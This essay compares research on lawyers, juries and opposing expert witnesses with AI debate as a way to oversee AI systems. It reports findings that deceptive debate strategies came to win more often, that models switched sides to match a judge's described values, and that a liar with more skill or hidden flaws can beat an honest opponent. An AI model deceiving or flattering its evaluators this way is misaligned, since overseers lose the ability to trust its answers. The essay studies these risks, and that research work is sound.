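Random assignment makes the share of innocent people about the same for both kinds of lawyer, but it doesn't reveal who they are.

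If we knew how often courts convict innocent people, we could at least put an upper limit on how many of the ten people helped by better lawyers were innocent. If 4% of the 80 people convicted with ordinary lawyers were innocent, which is close to the minimum that Gross, O'Brien and colleagues estimated for death sentences, that would be only about three people. At least seven of the ten would then be guilty. But the true rate may be higher, and it may differ for other crimes. Public defenders in Philadelphia also mostly changed the charge and the sentence, and convicting a guilty person of the wrong crime is an error too, such as murder when the defendant committed only manslaughter.

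### Pleas and investigation

Because most criminal cases end in guilty pleas, a defense lawyer usually has to persuade a prosecutor rather than a judge or jury. The prosecutor isn't neutral and may just want to avoid a trial. An innocent person facing a possible life sentence may be better off admitting to something minor, so the lawyer may serve the client well by making the record less accurate.

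Bellin, in *Attorney Competence in an Age of Plea Bargaining and Econometrics* (2014), argues that the Philadelphia public defenders' main skill was getting clients to plead guilty. If they had been better in court, or had found more evidence in their clients' favor, Bellin would expect them to have taken more cases to trial and won more of them. Instead, they settled more cases, and their clients were convicted about as often. Bellin suggests that they may have received better offers because the unit's ten or so lawyers regularly dealt with the same homicide prosecutors, like Galanter's repeat players.

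This is plausible, but the numbers don't rule out an advantage in court. Anderson and Heaton's estimate of the effect on conviction for any charge is consistent with anything from a 13-point fall to a 5-point rise. They also mention 89 cases with two defendants, one represented by a public defender and the other by appointed counsel. The public defenders' clients were acquitted of everything in 25 cases, and the others in 16. That difference could be luck, and some defendants had changed lawyers by then, but it is in the direction one would expect if the public defenders were also better in court. Careful preparation can lead to pleas too, because a client is more likely to believe that a case is hopeless if the lawyer has investigated it.

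Even at trial, a lawyer may win by finding a witness rather than by arguing well, but debaters who share the same text can't bring in a witness. The reassuring finding that public defenders' clients are convicted no more often than paying clients also comes largely from plea bargains, as Cornwell points out in *The trials of indigent defense*. Cornwell expects public defenders' smaller resources to hurt them more at trial.

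### When judge and jury disagree

Researchers who don't know the true answer can still get a second opinion. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked over 500 judges how they would have decided more than 3,000 criminal cases that they had watched juries decide. When judge and jury disagreed about guilt, the jury was more lenient 87% of the time, according to *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010).

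The judges also explained why they thought the jury had decided differently. Kalven and Zeisel attributed 54% of the disagreement to different views of the evidence and 40% to the jury's feelings about the defendant or the law. The remaining 6% came from either facts that only the judge knew or differences in quality between the lawyers. Judges and juries disagreed in fewer than 30% of trials, so differences between the lawyers accounted for disagreement in fewer than 2% of trials.

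This is some evidence against the view that the better advocate wins, but it's weaker than it looks. The judges were guessing at the jurors' reasons. The first questionnaire covered only whether the lawyers were experienced, not how well they had performed. Some of the 54% may also be due to lawyers, since a skillful cross-examination can make a jury distrust a witness. And if a lawyer's skill sways both the judge and the jury, they agree, so the case isn't counted as a disagreement.

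*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) partly repeated the study with more than 300 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. This time the researchers asked judges to record their own verdict before hearing the jury's, and they also surveyed the jurors and lawyers. Judges and juries again agreed in just over 70% of cases, and juries were again more lenient. The complexity of the evidence and the law explained little of the disagreement. Judges mostly seemed willing to convict on less proof than juries, especially when the evidence was of medium strength.

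The rate of agreement between judge and jury also limits how accurate their verdicts can be. If they disagree about guilt in a quarter of cases, exactly one of them is wrong in each of those cases. Even if they were right whenever they agreed, their average accuracy would be only 87.5%, and it could be much lower because they may agree on a wrong verdict. *Judges and Juries* (2018) notes that no data can settle which of them is right when they disagree.

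*Slipping Away from Justice* (Shinall, 2010) used 320 of the trials in the same four cities to test the effect of lawyers' skill directly. Judges, jurors and opposing lawyers had rated each lawyer from 1 to 7, and Shinall adjusted for things like the type of crime and the number of witnesses and exhibits. When the judge rated the defense lawyer one point higher, the chance of conviction was about 2 percentage points lower, a difference well within the range of chance variation. The judge's rating of the prosecutor made even less difference. But when jurors rated the prosecutor one point higher, the chance of conviction was about 30 percentage points higher.

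Shinall concludes that a prosecutor's skill matters a great deal and a defense lawyer's doesn't. But jurors received their questionnaires after the verdict, and those who had just voted to convict had an obvious reason to think the prosecutor did well. If skill had such a large effect, some of it should have shown up in the judges' ratings.

The small effects in the judges' ratings aren't conclusive either. Prosecutors' offices may give their best lawyers the weakest cases, which would hide the benefit of skill. About 80% of the defendants had court-appointed lawyers, and Shinall suspects that the sample contained no outstanding ones. In an earlier study that Shinall describes, students rated the lawyers in 50 trials. That study also found no significant effect on verdicts, but it was too small to be strong evidence.

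Judges notice large differences between lawyers. In the 2008 survey *What Judges Think of the Quality of Legal Representation*, Posner and Yoon found that judges often attributed these differences to the parties' resources, and that their answers implied judges and juries respond to them differently. A judge can often make up for a poor lawyer by researching the case, but a jury can't. A judge in an AI debate who can't look anything up is in the same position as a jury, and a weak judge may not know what to look for even with access to the sources.

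### Exonerations

Exonerations are cases where we know the court got it wrong. Anderson and Heaton cite a 2005 study by Talia Harmon and William Lofquist that compared exonerations in death penalty cases with executions of people believed to be innocent. It found evidence that the lawyers' skill affected the outcome. This suggests that a good lawyer can help the truth come out, sometimes years after the trial. But everyone in the comparison is believed to be innocent, so any lawyer who succeeds makes the result more accurate. The study can't show how often equally good lawyers get guilty people acquitted.

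The share of exonerated people who had a bad lawyer is also hard to interpret. If 30% had one, that would suggest bad lawyers cause wrongful convictions only if the share were lower among people who were rightly convicted. If that share were also 30%, the figures would show only that bad lawyers are common.

Known exonerations are also an unrepresentative sample of wrongful convictions. Many wrongful convictions come to light only because someone with time and skill keeps working on the case, which is more likely after a murder than after a theft. There is no corresponding list of guilty people who were acquitted, because an acquittal normally ends the case. Exoneration records could therefore show that bad lawyers contribute to wrongful convictions, but not how better lawyers would change the total number of wrong verdicts.

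### Laboratory trials with a known answer

Experimenters can avoid these problems by inventing the dispute. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) list four experimental works, published between 1972 and 2014, that compare how well adversarial and inquisitorial procedures bring out information and lead to accurate decisions. In an adversarial procedure the parties present their own cases, while in an inquisitorial one a neutral official investigates. Guerra and colleagues object that these experiments take the disputes as given and leave out costs, settlement and deterrence. That is a serious gap for court design, but it matters less for a comparison with AI debate.

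Michael Block and Jeffrey Parker worked on two of the four. In a related paper, *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (2000), they looked at cases in which the decisive facts never came out. They wanted to test Shin's theory that the two procedures treat such cases differently. This is very hard to test with court records because nobody knows what stayed hidden.

These experiments compare procedures, whereas the lawyer studies compare advocates within one procedure. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) connects the two questions with a model. In its adversarial court, the decision depends on the difference between the most favorable piece of evidence from each side. Its neutral investigator averages all the evidence. In the model, neither method is always better, because the parties have more information but the investigator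 is unbiased.

For example, a homeowner sues an insurer over storm damage that really cost $50,000. Honest appraisals are equally likely to fall anywhere between $40,000 and $60,000. Each side shows the court only its best appraisal, and the court awards the amount halfway between them. If both sides pay for four appraisals, the award is right on average, with a typical error of about $2,300. That is more accurate than an investigator who could afford only four appraisals, whose typical error would be about $2,900.

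But suppose the insurer pays for 19 appraisals and the homeowner for one. The insurer's lowest appraisal will average about $41,000 and the homeowner's only appraisal about $50,000, so the average award falls to $45,500. This happens even though nobody has lied and the court has treated both sides alike. The court could correct for the difference if it knew how many appraisals each side had paid for. AI debate has a similar problem if one debater can generate and test many more arguments than the other before choosing which to show the judge.

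Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, reports that experimental subjects given a choice consistently prefer adversarial procedures, even if they come from countries that use inquisitorial ones. People may like having an advocate for reasons unrelated to whether the verdict is right, so judges' liking for AI debate wouldn't be evidence that it works.

### Truth's advantage in court

Measuring how much being right helps a side win requires holding the lawyers' skill constant and changing which side is right. Courts can randomly assign lawyers to defendants but can't randomly assign guilt, so their records are compatible both with the view that the side that is right wins and with the view that the side with the better lawyer wins.

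The studies of public defenders also look at what happens when only one side improves. A better defense lawyer argues for the truth when the client is innocent and against it when the client is guilty, while the prosecutor stays the same. In self-play, the same model argues both sides, so a more capable model improves both at once. Even if we knew how many innocent people Philadelphia's public defenders had saved from conviction, we wouldn't know what would happen if the prosecutors became equally good.

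Researchers could test this with staged trials. They would write two versions of a case, one where the defendant is guilty and one where someone else is, with slightly different evidence. They would randomly assign lawyers of known ability to each side of each version and have separate juries decide. They could then see whether raising both lawyers' skill widened or narrowed the gap in conviction rates between the guilty and innocent versions. Debate experiments use much the same design when they randomly choose which debater argues for the correct answer.

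## Jurors who understand less than the experts they hear

Courts come closest to AI debate when two scientists disagree before a jury about, say, whether a chemical causes cancer. The gap in understanding between the scientists and the jury then matters more than any gap between the lawyers.

Such disputes are common. *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) cites a survey of 529 civil trials, of which 86% included expert testimony, with nearly four experts per trial on average. In 57% of the trials, experts from the same general field opposed each other. Lawyers can also widen the gap in knowledge between jurors and experts by using their challenges to keep people with relevant knowledge off the jury.

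### When jurors can't follow the testimony

Cooper and colleagues showed 54 adults a one-hour video of a trial based on real cases. A worker claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had caused his cancer, and each side called one scientist. The worker's expert talked about liver damage in the simple version of his testimony and "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy" in the complex version. Four graduate students in molecular biology confirmed that both versions conveyed the same information. The researchers also varied his credentials, which were either outstanding or more modest. The company's expert always had outstanding credentials and gave complex testimony.

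| Testimony of the worker's expert | His credentials | Jurors siding with the worker | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | Outstanding | 91% | 96% |
| Complex | Modest | 64% | 49% |
| Simple | Outstanding | 64% | 53% |
| Simple | Modest | 83% | 70% |

Credentials helped the expert when his testimony was complex, but made no significant difference when it was simple. Cooper and colleagues conclude that jurors who can't judge an argument rely on who is making it. In the table, an expert with outstanding credentials also seems to have done better when he was harder to understand. The researchers hadn't predicted this and had no good explanation for it. If AI judges or human judges respond the same way, using them to train debaters would reward arguments that are hard to understand.

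However, the groups were very small, and 91% and 64% correspond to roughly 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16. A standard test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.18, although the article reports 0.001. The jurors' estimates of the cause differ much more clearly between the groups.

The experiment also can't show that relying on credentials was a mistake, because it didn't establish which scientist was right. Someone who can't follow either argument may do well to trust the better-qualified expert. But credentials can't help a judge choose between two copies of the same AI model, because both copies have the same ones.

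Credentials mattered less in more recent and much larger experiments. *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) reports three studies in which 1,853 mock jurors evaluated an expert's testimony about DNA left by touch. The expert's education, gender and personal contact with the evidence had no consistent effect on verdicts. The only consistent predictor was how satisfying jurors found the explanation. This is only partly reassuring, because a fluent false explanation can also satisfy jurors, and they may not know it is false.

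### Whether cross-examination exposes bad science

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to keep unreliable science out of court. It expected cross-examination and opposing evidence to protect jurors from any unreliable science that judges still admitted. The psychologist Margaret Kovera describes 30 years of research on these safeguards in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

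Kovera and a colleague asked judges whether they would admit a psychologist's study in a sexual harassment case. Some versions of the study were sound. Others had no control group, contained a confound (a second factor that could explain the result), or let the experimenter's expectations influence the outcome. The quality of the study didn't affect the judges' decisions. Lawyers who read the same materials did no better. They criticized the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones, and 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony.

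Jurors missed the same flaws. A scientifically informed cross-examination helped them recognize the problem when a study had no control group, but not when a study failed to measure what it was supposed to measure or when a psychological test gave unreliable results. This may be because a missing control group is easy to explain, since the lawyer only has to ask what the results were compared with. The other two problems require some knowledge of how psychologists check their measurements. Valerie Hans likewise lists research methods, statistics and probability estimates among the kinds of scientific evidence that jurors find most challenging.

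Jurors recognized some flaws but not others after well-informed cross-examination pointed them out. The view that truth wins before a weak judge assumes that the judge can recognize a flaw once someone has pointed it out, so these results support that assumption only in part. An ordinary trial may go worse, because a lawyer who hasn't noticed a flaw can't ask about it. AI debate has an advantage here, because the opponent asking the questions is as expert as the debater answering them.

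### Scepticism and sensitivity

A court can let an opposing expert explain what is wrong with an expert's testimony instead of appointing its own neutral expert. Kovera and Lora Levett tested this with a written trial transcript in which a defense expert relied on either sound or flawed research. Some mock jurors read only that expert's testimony. Others also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who criticized the research methods in one version but not in another.

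Jurors convicted more often when they had read the prosecution expert's testimony, whether the defense expert's research was sound or flawed and whether or not the prosecution expert had criticized its methods. The jurors had become more doubtful of experts in general. Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, found the same reaction across three studies with different cases and materials.

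Psychologists distinguish this general scepticism, which lowers jurors' trust in every expert, from sensitivity. Sensitive jurors trust an expert less if the research is bad, and at least as much as before if it is good.

The distinction also comes up in research on experts who explain to jurors why eyewitnesses make mistakes. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* cites a summary by Leippe and Eisenstadt of 12 studies from before 1995. In ten of them, the expert made jurors more sceptical of eyewitnesses. Eight of the studies could also show whether jurors got better at telling good eyewitness evidence from bad, and jurors improved in only two of those.

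Suppose that 70 out of 100 jurors believe an expert who testifies unopposed, whether the research is sound or flawed. Then an opposing expert testifies, and the number of believers changes:

| | If jurors become sceptical | If jurors become sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Expert with sound research | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Expert with flawed research | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

Belief in the flawed research falls in both columns, so an experiment that tested only flawed research would seem to show that the opposing expert had educated the jury, even if jurors had simply stopped trusting anyone.

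Now suppose these jurors train an AI model, and its reward is the share of them who believe its answer. Without an opponent, sound and flawed answers both earn 0.7. Before sceptical jurors, both earn 0.5, so the reward still does not favour sound answers. Before sensitive jurors, a sound answer earns 0.8 and a flawed one 0.4, which gives the model a strong incentive to answer soundly.

A judge who doubts both sides of a debate equally will pick the winner based on something other than the quality of the arguments, such as the judge's initial opinion or a debater's confident style. Training debaters on these verdicts would then reward judge hacking.

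Scepticism can still help someone make a single decision. If most of the experts who testified were wrong, jurors who discounted all of them would make fewer mistakes, but the jurors' scepticism wouldn't teach the experts to be right.

Opposing experts can make jurors more sensitive to flaws in another expert's evidence. In an experiment by Jones and Kovera, the standard opposing testimony didn't work, but it helped when the expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws and how they undermined the conclusion. The way an expert presents a correct criticism therefore seems to matter as well as its content.

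The judge's sensitivity to the quality of evidence also has to affect the verdict, because the verdict determines the debaters' reward. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* (2021), people eligible for jury service rated testimony based on research as stronger than testimony based on clinical intuition, but this difference didn't consistently appear in their verdicts.

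### Competing experts and a known answer

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth*, used math problems instead of a trial, so they knew which answer was right. Their 324 participants had a minute to choose between two answers to a problem from the SAT, an American college admissions test. They earned 50 cents for a correct answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one.

Before each problem, two participants became experts and saw the correct answer. One expert earned money for every juror who answered correctly, and the other for every juror who answered wrongly. The jurors knew about these incentives but not which expert had which, and both experts could lie. Standard game theory predicts that these jurors will ignore the experts.

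| What the experts did | Change in a juror's chance of answering correctly, compared with having no experts |
|---|---|
| Each named an answer | 14 points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Each named an answer, with a 50% chance that the experimenter corrected any lie | 23 points higher |
| They exchanged reasons | 44 points higher |
| Each named an answer and paid $1 for lying | 51 points higher |

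Just hearing two experts name an answer helped jurors mainly when both named the same one, which was almost always correct. AI debaters have to disagree, so their judge can't rely on agreement. The $1 penalty worked very well, but someone has to know the correct answer to impose it.

The exchange of reasons resembles AI debate much more closely. Each expert could give up to three reasons and respond to the opponent's. The expert who gained from correct answers always told the truth and the other always lied, so the jurors always heard a disagreement. The jurors still did far better, even though lying carried no penalty and they didn't know whom to trust. The reasons themselves must have helped, so this is good evidence that truth wins.

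But the reasons hardly helped on hard problems. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, divided the problems according to whether more or less than half of the people without experts had solved them. These were the average earnings per problem, out of a possible 50 cents:

| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 29 cents | 2 cents |
| Experts named an answer | 25 cents | 13 cents |
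| Experts exchanged reasons | 45 cents | 12 cents |

If jurors answered every problem, 45 cents would mean about 95% correct answers, and 12 cents about 62%. So the experts' reasons helped a lot on problems that many people could solve alone, but on hard ones, jurors did no better than when the experts only named an answer. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the explanations were too difficult to follow, or that the experts just accused each other of lying, much as in the stalemate over RSA-2048 that Barnes and Christiano described.

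The 2009 article also compares jurors with high and low SAT math scores. Without experts, the stronger jurors earned 16 cents per problem and the weaker ones 9 cents. After an exchange of reasons, they earned 34 and 27 cents. The reasons seem to have helped both groups about equally, which is encouraging because it means the weaker jurors could use them. Boudreau and McCubbins conclude instead that the reasons closed the gap, because the difference after the exchange wasn't statistically significant. But the gap was seven cents in both cases, and it was significant without experts only because that estimate was more precise.

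The experts in these experiments were other participants who had seen the answer, not mathematicians, so they had more information than the jurors but not necessarily more ability. On a hard problem, the honest expert may not have known how to explain why the answer was right. A specialist might explain it better, but a specialist arguing for a wrong answer might also be a more skilled liar. Experiments with strong AI debaters can test which effect is larger.

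### Deliberation, instructions and stakes

Mock jurors often decide alone, while real jurors discuss the case, receive instructions from a judge and know that their verdict will affect someone's life. Mock-jury experiments might therefore make juries look worse than they are.

The clearest evidence for this concerns deliberation. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, had groups reach a unanimous verdict after hearing two opposing experts, one of whom had much better research. Everyone heard a cross-examination about matters such as the experts' credentials, and half also heard one about the flaws in the weaker research. Hearing about the flaws made individual jurors more likely to side with the better research, because they noticed the difference in quality rather than becoming more sceptical in general.

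In the group discussions, jurors who favored the better research were more persuasive if they also talked about matters such as the experts' credentials. A jury could therefore reach the right verdict partly through arguments that had little to do with the science. These arguments helped because the jurors making them already favored the right expert, and jurors who favored the wrong one could presumably use them too.

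The Fahs-Beck Fund's *Mock jurors' judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021) summarizes a smaller experiment with 55 students. Deliberation moved their judgments towards the better expert, especially among students who were less inclined to think things through. Cross-examination also helped them recognize the weaker expert. Both experiments suggest that a jury can do better than its members would alone. But judges in AI debate usually decide alone, so mock jurors who decide alone are the more relevant comparison.

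The objection about instructions is weaker. The jurors in the PCB trial heard a judge's instructions at the start and the end, but still seemed to rely on the experts' credentials when the testimony was complex. Cooper and colleagues also cite research in which some jurors failed to understand more than half of a judge's instructions. Other kinds of help may be more useful. Hans recommends letting jurors take notes, ask questions and discuss the evidence during the trial.

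It is harder to know how much real stakes would matter. Cooper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people heard a proposal for new university exams. Those whom the exams would affect judged the proposal by its arguments, while the others relied on who had written it. So real jurors may well pay closer attention than mock jurors, but that helps only if they can understand the testimony. The judges and lawyers in Kovera's research had professional experience of such decisions and still missed many of the same flaws, though their cases were hypothetical too. Jurors from long civil trials have told researchers that the evidence was difficult but manageable, though nobody could check whether their verdicts were correct.

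## Whether identical debaters remove the inequality

Unlike courts, which can't give both sides the same lawyer, AI developers can have two copies of one model argue against each other. Michael and colleagues offer this as an answer to critics of adversarial trials. Copies start out with the same skill and can read the same documents, so neither side has the better advocate. AI systems can also run long debates much more cheaply than people can in court. If they are right, AI debate can mostly avoid the problem found in the studies of public defenders.

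Using two copies of the same model is a good reply to Galanter's worry about rich and poor parties, but it only stops differences in skill from deciding the verdict. If being right didn't help a debater, the judge would pick the right answer only half the time. Michael and colleagues accept that whether weighing two hostile accounts of the facts leads to the truth is an open question. Khan and colleagues measured how much being right helps, and their debates between unequal models show how much extra skill would cancel that advantage.

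### Copies debating a hidden story

In the main test of Khan and colleagues' hidden-story debates, GPT-4-Turbo argued both sides with the same instructions. For each turn, it wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive one. Like the judge, that copy hadn't read the story.

Khan and colleagues trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how well they explained their decisions and how often they agreed with each other. The 21 judges made 953 judgments about 47 questions. The researchers also ran the experiment with AI models as judges:

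| What the judge had to go on | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate clearly helped both kinds of judge. The human judges' accuracy was close to the highest one could expect, since people who can read the whole story answer about 89% of questions of this type correctly, and perhaps somewhat more of the unambiguous ones used here. Letting the human judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy.

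The identical debaters didn't always argue equally well. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, and in 26% it hadn't properly answered its opponent.

### How much extra skill a liar needs

The debaters in Khan and colleagues' tournament differed mainly in the model behind them and in how many drafts they could choose from. They played 40 pairings, swapping sides so that each debater defended both the right and the wrong answers to the same 291 questions. If H is the honest debater's rating for defending right answers and L is its opponent's rating for defending wrong ones, then:

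```
honest debater's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((L - H) / 400))
```

When copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated before the model judge, the honest copy won 75.6% of the time. By the formula, this is a 196-point difference between H and L. Since the copies are equally skilled, the difference comes from arguing for the truth. If extra skill raises both of a debater's ratings equally, a liar who is 196 points more skilled than its honest opponent will win half the time.

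The formula predicts these win rates for the stronger debater, assuming that being right is worth 196 points to both sides:

| Lead in skill | Wins when right | Wins when wrong | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 76% | 24% | 50% |
| 100 points | 85% | 36% | 61% |
| 196 points | 91% | 50% | 70% |
| 300 points | 95% | 64% | 80% |

So a debater that wins more than about 70% of its debates against another should also win most of those in which it defends the wrong answer. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, one debater exceeded 70% in five of the 40 pairings, and the loser in all five was a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. In one of these pairings, GPT-4-Turbo won 82% of the debates, which corresponds to a lead of about 330 points. The formula predicts that it won about two thirds of the debates in which it defended the wrong answer.

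That is a prediction, because the published win rates combine both sides. If anything, it is too favorable to the honest side, since being right helped weaker debaters less. The tournament mostly matched debaters of similar strength, so random pairing would produce more lopsided debates. The gap between two models that OpenAI offered at the same time was therefore enough to cancel the advantage of being right. This supports Galanter's view of unequal contests and strengthens the case for using copies of the same model.

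Human judges seem harder to mislead. Their 88% accuracy implies that arguing for the true answer gave a debater a 346-point rating advantage, but ratings based on model judges are a poor guide to what persuades people. Those ratings put one version of Claude 2.1 about 139 points above a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, yet human judges were about equally accurate whichever model was debating.

### What happens as both copies improve

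Khan and colleagues' most encouraging finding is that judges were right more often when the two copies debating were of a more persuasive model. In consultancy, judges were right less often with more persuasive consultants, because greater persuasiveness mostly helped those defending wrong answers.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues tested this on the same kind of question in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025). They wrote 35 sets of instructions for debaters, grouped into families such as rationality, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 rounds, they dropped the half that won least often and had a model write variations on the rest. With a small model and ten questions, the instructions that won more debates also led to more accurate judges (correlation of 0.892).

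One family of instructions was deliberately inept, which probably strengthened the correlation, since it is easy to show that hopeless debaters are worse than competent ones. More worryingly, deceptive strategies overtook rational ones in the last two rounds, after trailing for most of the run. This suggests that the best way to win can change as debaters improve, though it doesn't mean that the judge became less accurate. In 2024, Kenton and others also found a weaker link between skill and accuracy.

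Khan and colleagues' results come from models from 2024 or earlier on a single reading task. When the researchers had GPT-4 debate general-knowledge questions, with no hidden text and the weaker Claude 2 as judge, the debates didn't improve Claude's answers. Elasky and colleagues note that debate also helps less on reading questions when the judge can see the passage, so some of the gain may come from the debaters finding the right quotation.

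The 196-point value therefore does not apply everywhere. Carro and colleagues had people judge copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and measured 57.6% accuracy, which would correspond to only about 53 points. The two figures are hard to compare, though, because the judges in that study started with opinions on the subject.

### When one answer is easier to argue

Two copies of a model may argue equally well and still have unequal cases. The true answer might depend on hints spread over several chapters, while one striking quotation seems to support the false answer. In 26% of the wrong verdicts in Khan and colleagues' debates, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

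An average win rate can hide this problem. If honest copies win 75% of debates, the honest side might have a 75% chance on every question, or it might always win on three quarters of the questions and always lose on the rest. In the second case, running more debates wouldn't help, and training would teach the model to give false answers to a quarter of the questions.

Khan and colleagues' data suggest that their task was closer to the first case. Several human judges answered each question, each after reading a separately written debate. When the researchers combined these verdicts, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%, leaving only one or two of the 47 questions wrong. Combining verdicts would not have corrected so many errors if the false answer had been easier to defend on many questions. However, the researchers had deliberately picked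 questions with clear answers.

Results look different on questions of opinion. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and contested issues, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When both sides wrote simultaneously, the judge chose the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time, whichever models were arguing. One side may have had the better arguments, or the judge may have agreed with it from the start. Neither explanation depends on the debaters' skill, so having two copies of the same model debate wouldn't change this pattern.

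This inequality favors the honest debater when the evidence is easy to show and fits what the judge already believes, but the dishonest one when the truth is subtle or surprising. Michael and colleagues studied debates between people and found that the dishonest debater had played to the judge's mistaken intuition in 29% of the wrong verdicts.

### Arguing for what the model believes

Copies of a model share its beliefs, so when they take opposite sides, one of them has to argue against what it believes. Carro and colleagues tested whether this matters in the same 2025 experiment. Before the debates, they asked each model for its view on every question several times, in different words, and dropped any question that a model answered inconsistently. All four models won more often when they defended their own view.

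This favors truth if the model's beliefs are mostly true. But when the model is mistaken, the copy defending the truth has to argue for an answer it doesn't believe, and debate may reinforce the mistake.

The evidence that belief makes a model more persuasive is weaker than it first appears. Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare individual arguments without telling it what the models believed. It rated arguments that went against a model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant, and found that they used more evidence. So the models seemed to write better arguments for the side that lost more often. One explanation is that the judge shared many of the debaters' opinions and voted accordingly. The researchers think the judge's prior beliefs mattered a lot. Because the questions had no correct answers, the experiment can't show whether belief helped the judge reach the truth.

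Khan and colleagues saw a more direct effect of belief. Their debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which the researchers blame on the training that makes chatbots honest. They reduced the concessions by rewriting the instructions and using the most plausible wrong answer to each question. If a model always concedes when it is wrong, the judge will be right every time, but we learn nothing about how well debate would work with a model that is willing to lie. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results would hold for deceptive models.

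The lawyers that Agan, Freedman and Owens studied similarly seemed to try less hard for clients the court assigned to them than for clients who hired them, so having the same advocate doesn't guarantee the same effort. Two copies in a debate get the same reward for winning, but their earlier training may have discouraged lying, which could make the copy defending the wrong answer argue less hard.

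One remedy for the inequality is to train the model to win from either side, but this could teach it to lie as readily as it tells the truth. The honest side would then lose the part of its advantage that came from the model's reluctance to lie rather than from weaknesses in the false answer. Experiments that use only chatbots that seem honest may therefore overestimate how well debate will work after this training.

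Letting debaters choose their own side doesn't guarantee that they will defend what they believe. When Carro and colleagues gave models a description of a judge whose values conflicted with the models' view, the models often switched to the side the judge would favor. They rarely switched without the description.

### Hiding flaws and finding them

A liar and an honest opponent have different tasks, even if they are equally able. Obfuscated arguments are the extreme case, because the liar can hide a flaw that neither side can find, and equal ability then favors the liar. An honest debater with much more computing power might find the flaw, but the developer can't give the honest side more power without knowing which side is honest. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed, therefore tries to make finding the flaw unnecessary.

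Michael and colleagues didn't find obfuscation to be a significant problem when people debated stories, and they attributed only 4% of the wrong verdicts in debates to confusing exchanges. Lying seemed to take more work, since dishonest debaters often needed longer to write. The researchers showed the judge both statements at once so that the delay wouldn't give the liar away. But an honest debater can often expose a lie about a story by quoting one passage, while a flaw in a long scientific argument may take far more work to find, so these results don't carry over to the questions where obfuscation is most worrying.

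### Different jobs in the same debate

In many designs, one copy of a model proposes an answer and another criticizes it. The copies may have the same abilities overall, but writing a solution and attacking one are different tasks, and the judge may find one side more convincing. Kenton and colleagues found that, without word limits, the critic came to win almost every time.

A judge who always sides with the critic doesn't systematically favor truth or error. If the proposer is right on 70 of 100 questions, this judge gets those 70 wrong. The proposer also gets no reward for being right, so it can't learn to be right more often.

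The order of speaking can create a similar inequality. When the debaters in Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment took turns, the judge favored the second speaker in almost every pairing. The second speaker could respond to the first speaker's latest argument, and nobody could answer the second speaker's last statement. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, both sides wrote simultaneously, which avoids this problem. But a critic can't criticize an answer before seeing it, so designs with a proposer and a critic need another way to deal with the imbalance.

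### Shared blind spots

Suppose a model misreads an engineering table and concludes that a weak bridge can carry heavy trucks. One copy of the model argues that the bridge is safe and the other that it is dangerous. The second copy is right, but it misreads the table in the same way, so it doesn't know that the table supports its case. If the judge also misreads the table, the mistake will go unnoticed.

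Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more alike when models come from the same developer or share a basic design. Copies of the same model presumably make even more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so shared errors may become a bigger problem.

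None of these experiments involved debates, and a debate may bring out knowledge that a model doesn't use when it answers alone. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how well models correct an error in their own output with how well they correct the same kind of error when someone else presents it. The average "blind spot" was 64.5%, where 0% would mean models corrected both equally well. A copy that reads its twin's argument as an opponent's statement might therefore catch errors that the twin missed. This would help with mistakes the model can recognize, but not with something like the misread table, where it lacks the right information.

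A debater tends to miss its copy's errors when they come from blind spots the two share. Using a different model as the opponent may not fix this. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims. Choosing models from different families made their errors less correlated but did not reduce their shared blind spot. Two different models are also unlikely to be equally persuasive, so using them would bring back the imbalance that copies were meant to remove.

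## Human judges before stronger AI debaters

Even when copies of one model argue both sides, they still outmatch the judge, and the gap may be large because AI systems have become very persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were more persuasive than human persuaders, including some who were skilled and highly motivated.

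### Correcting mistaken beliefs

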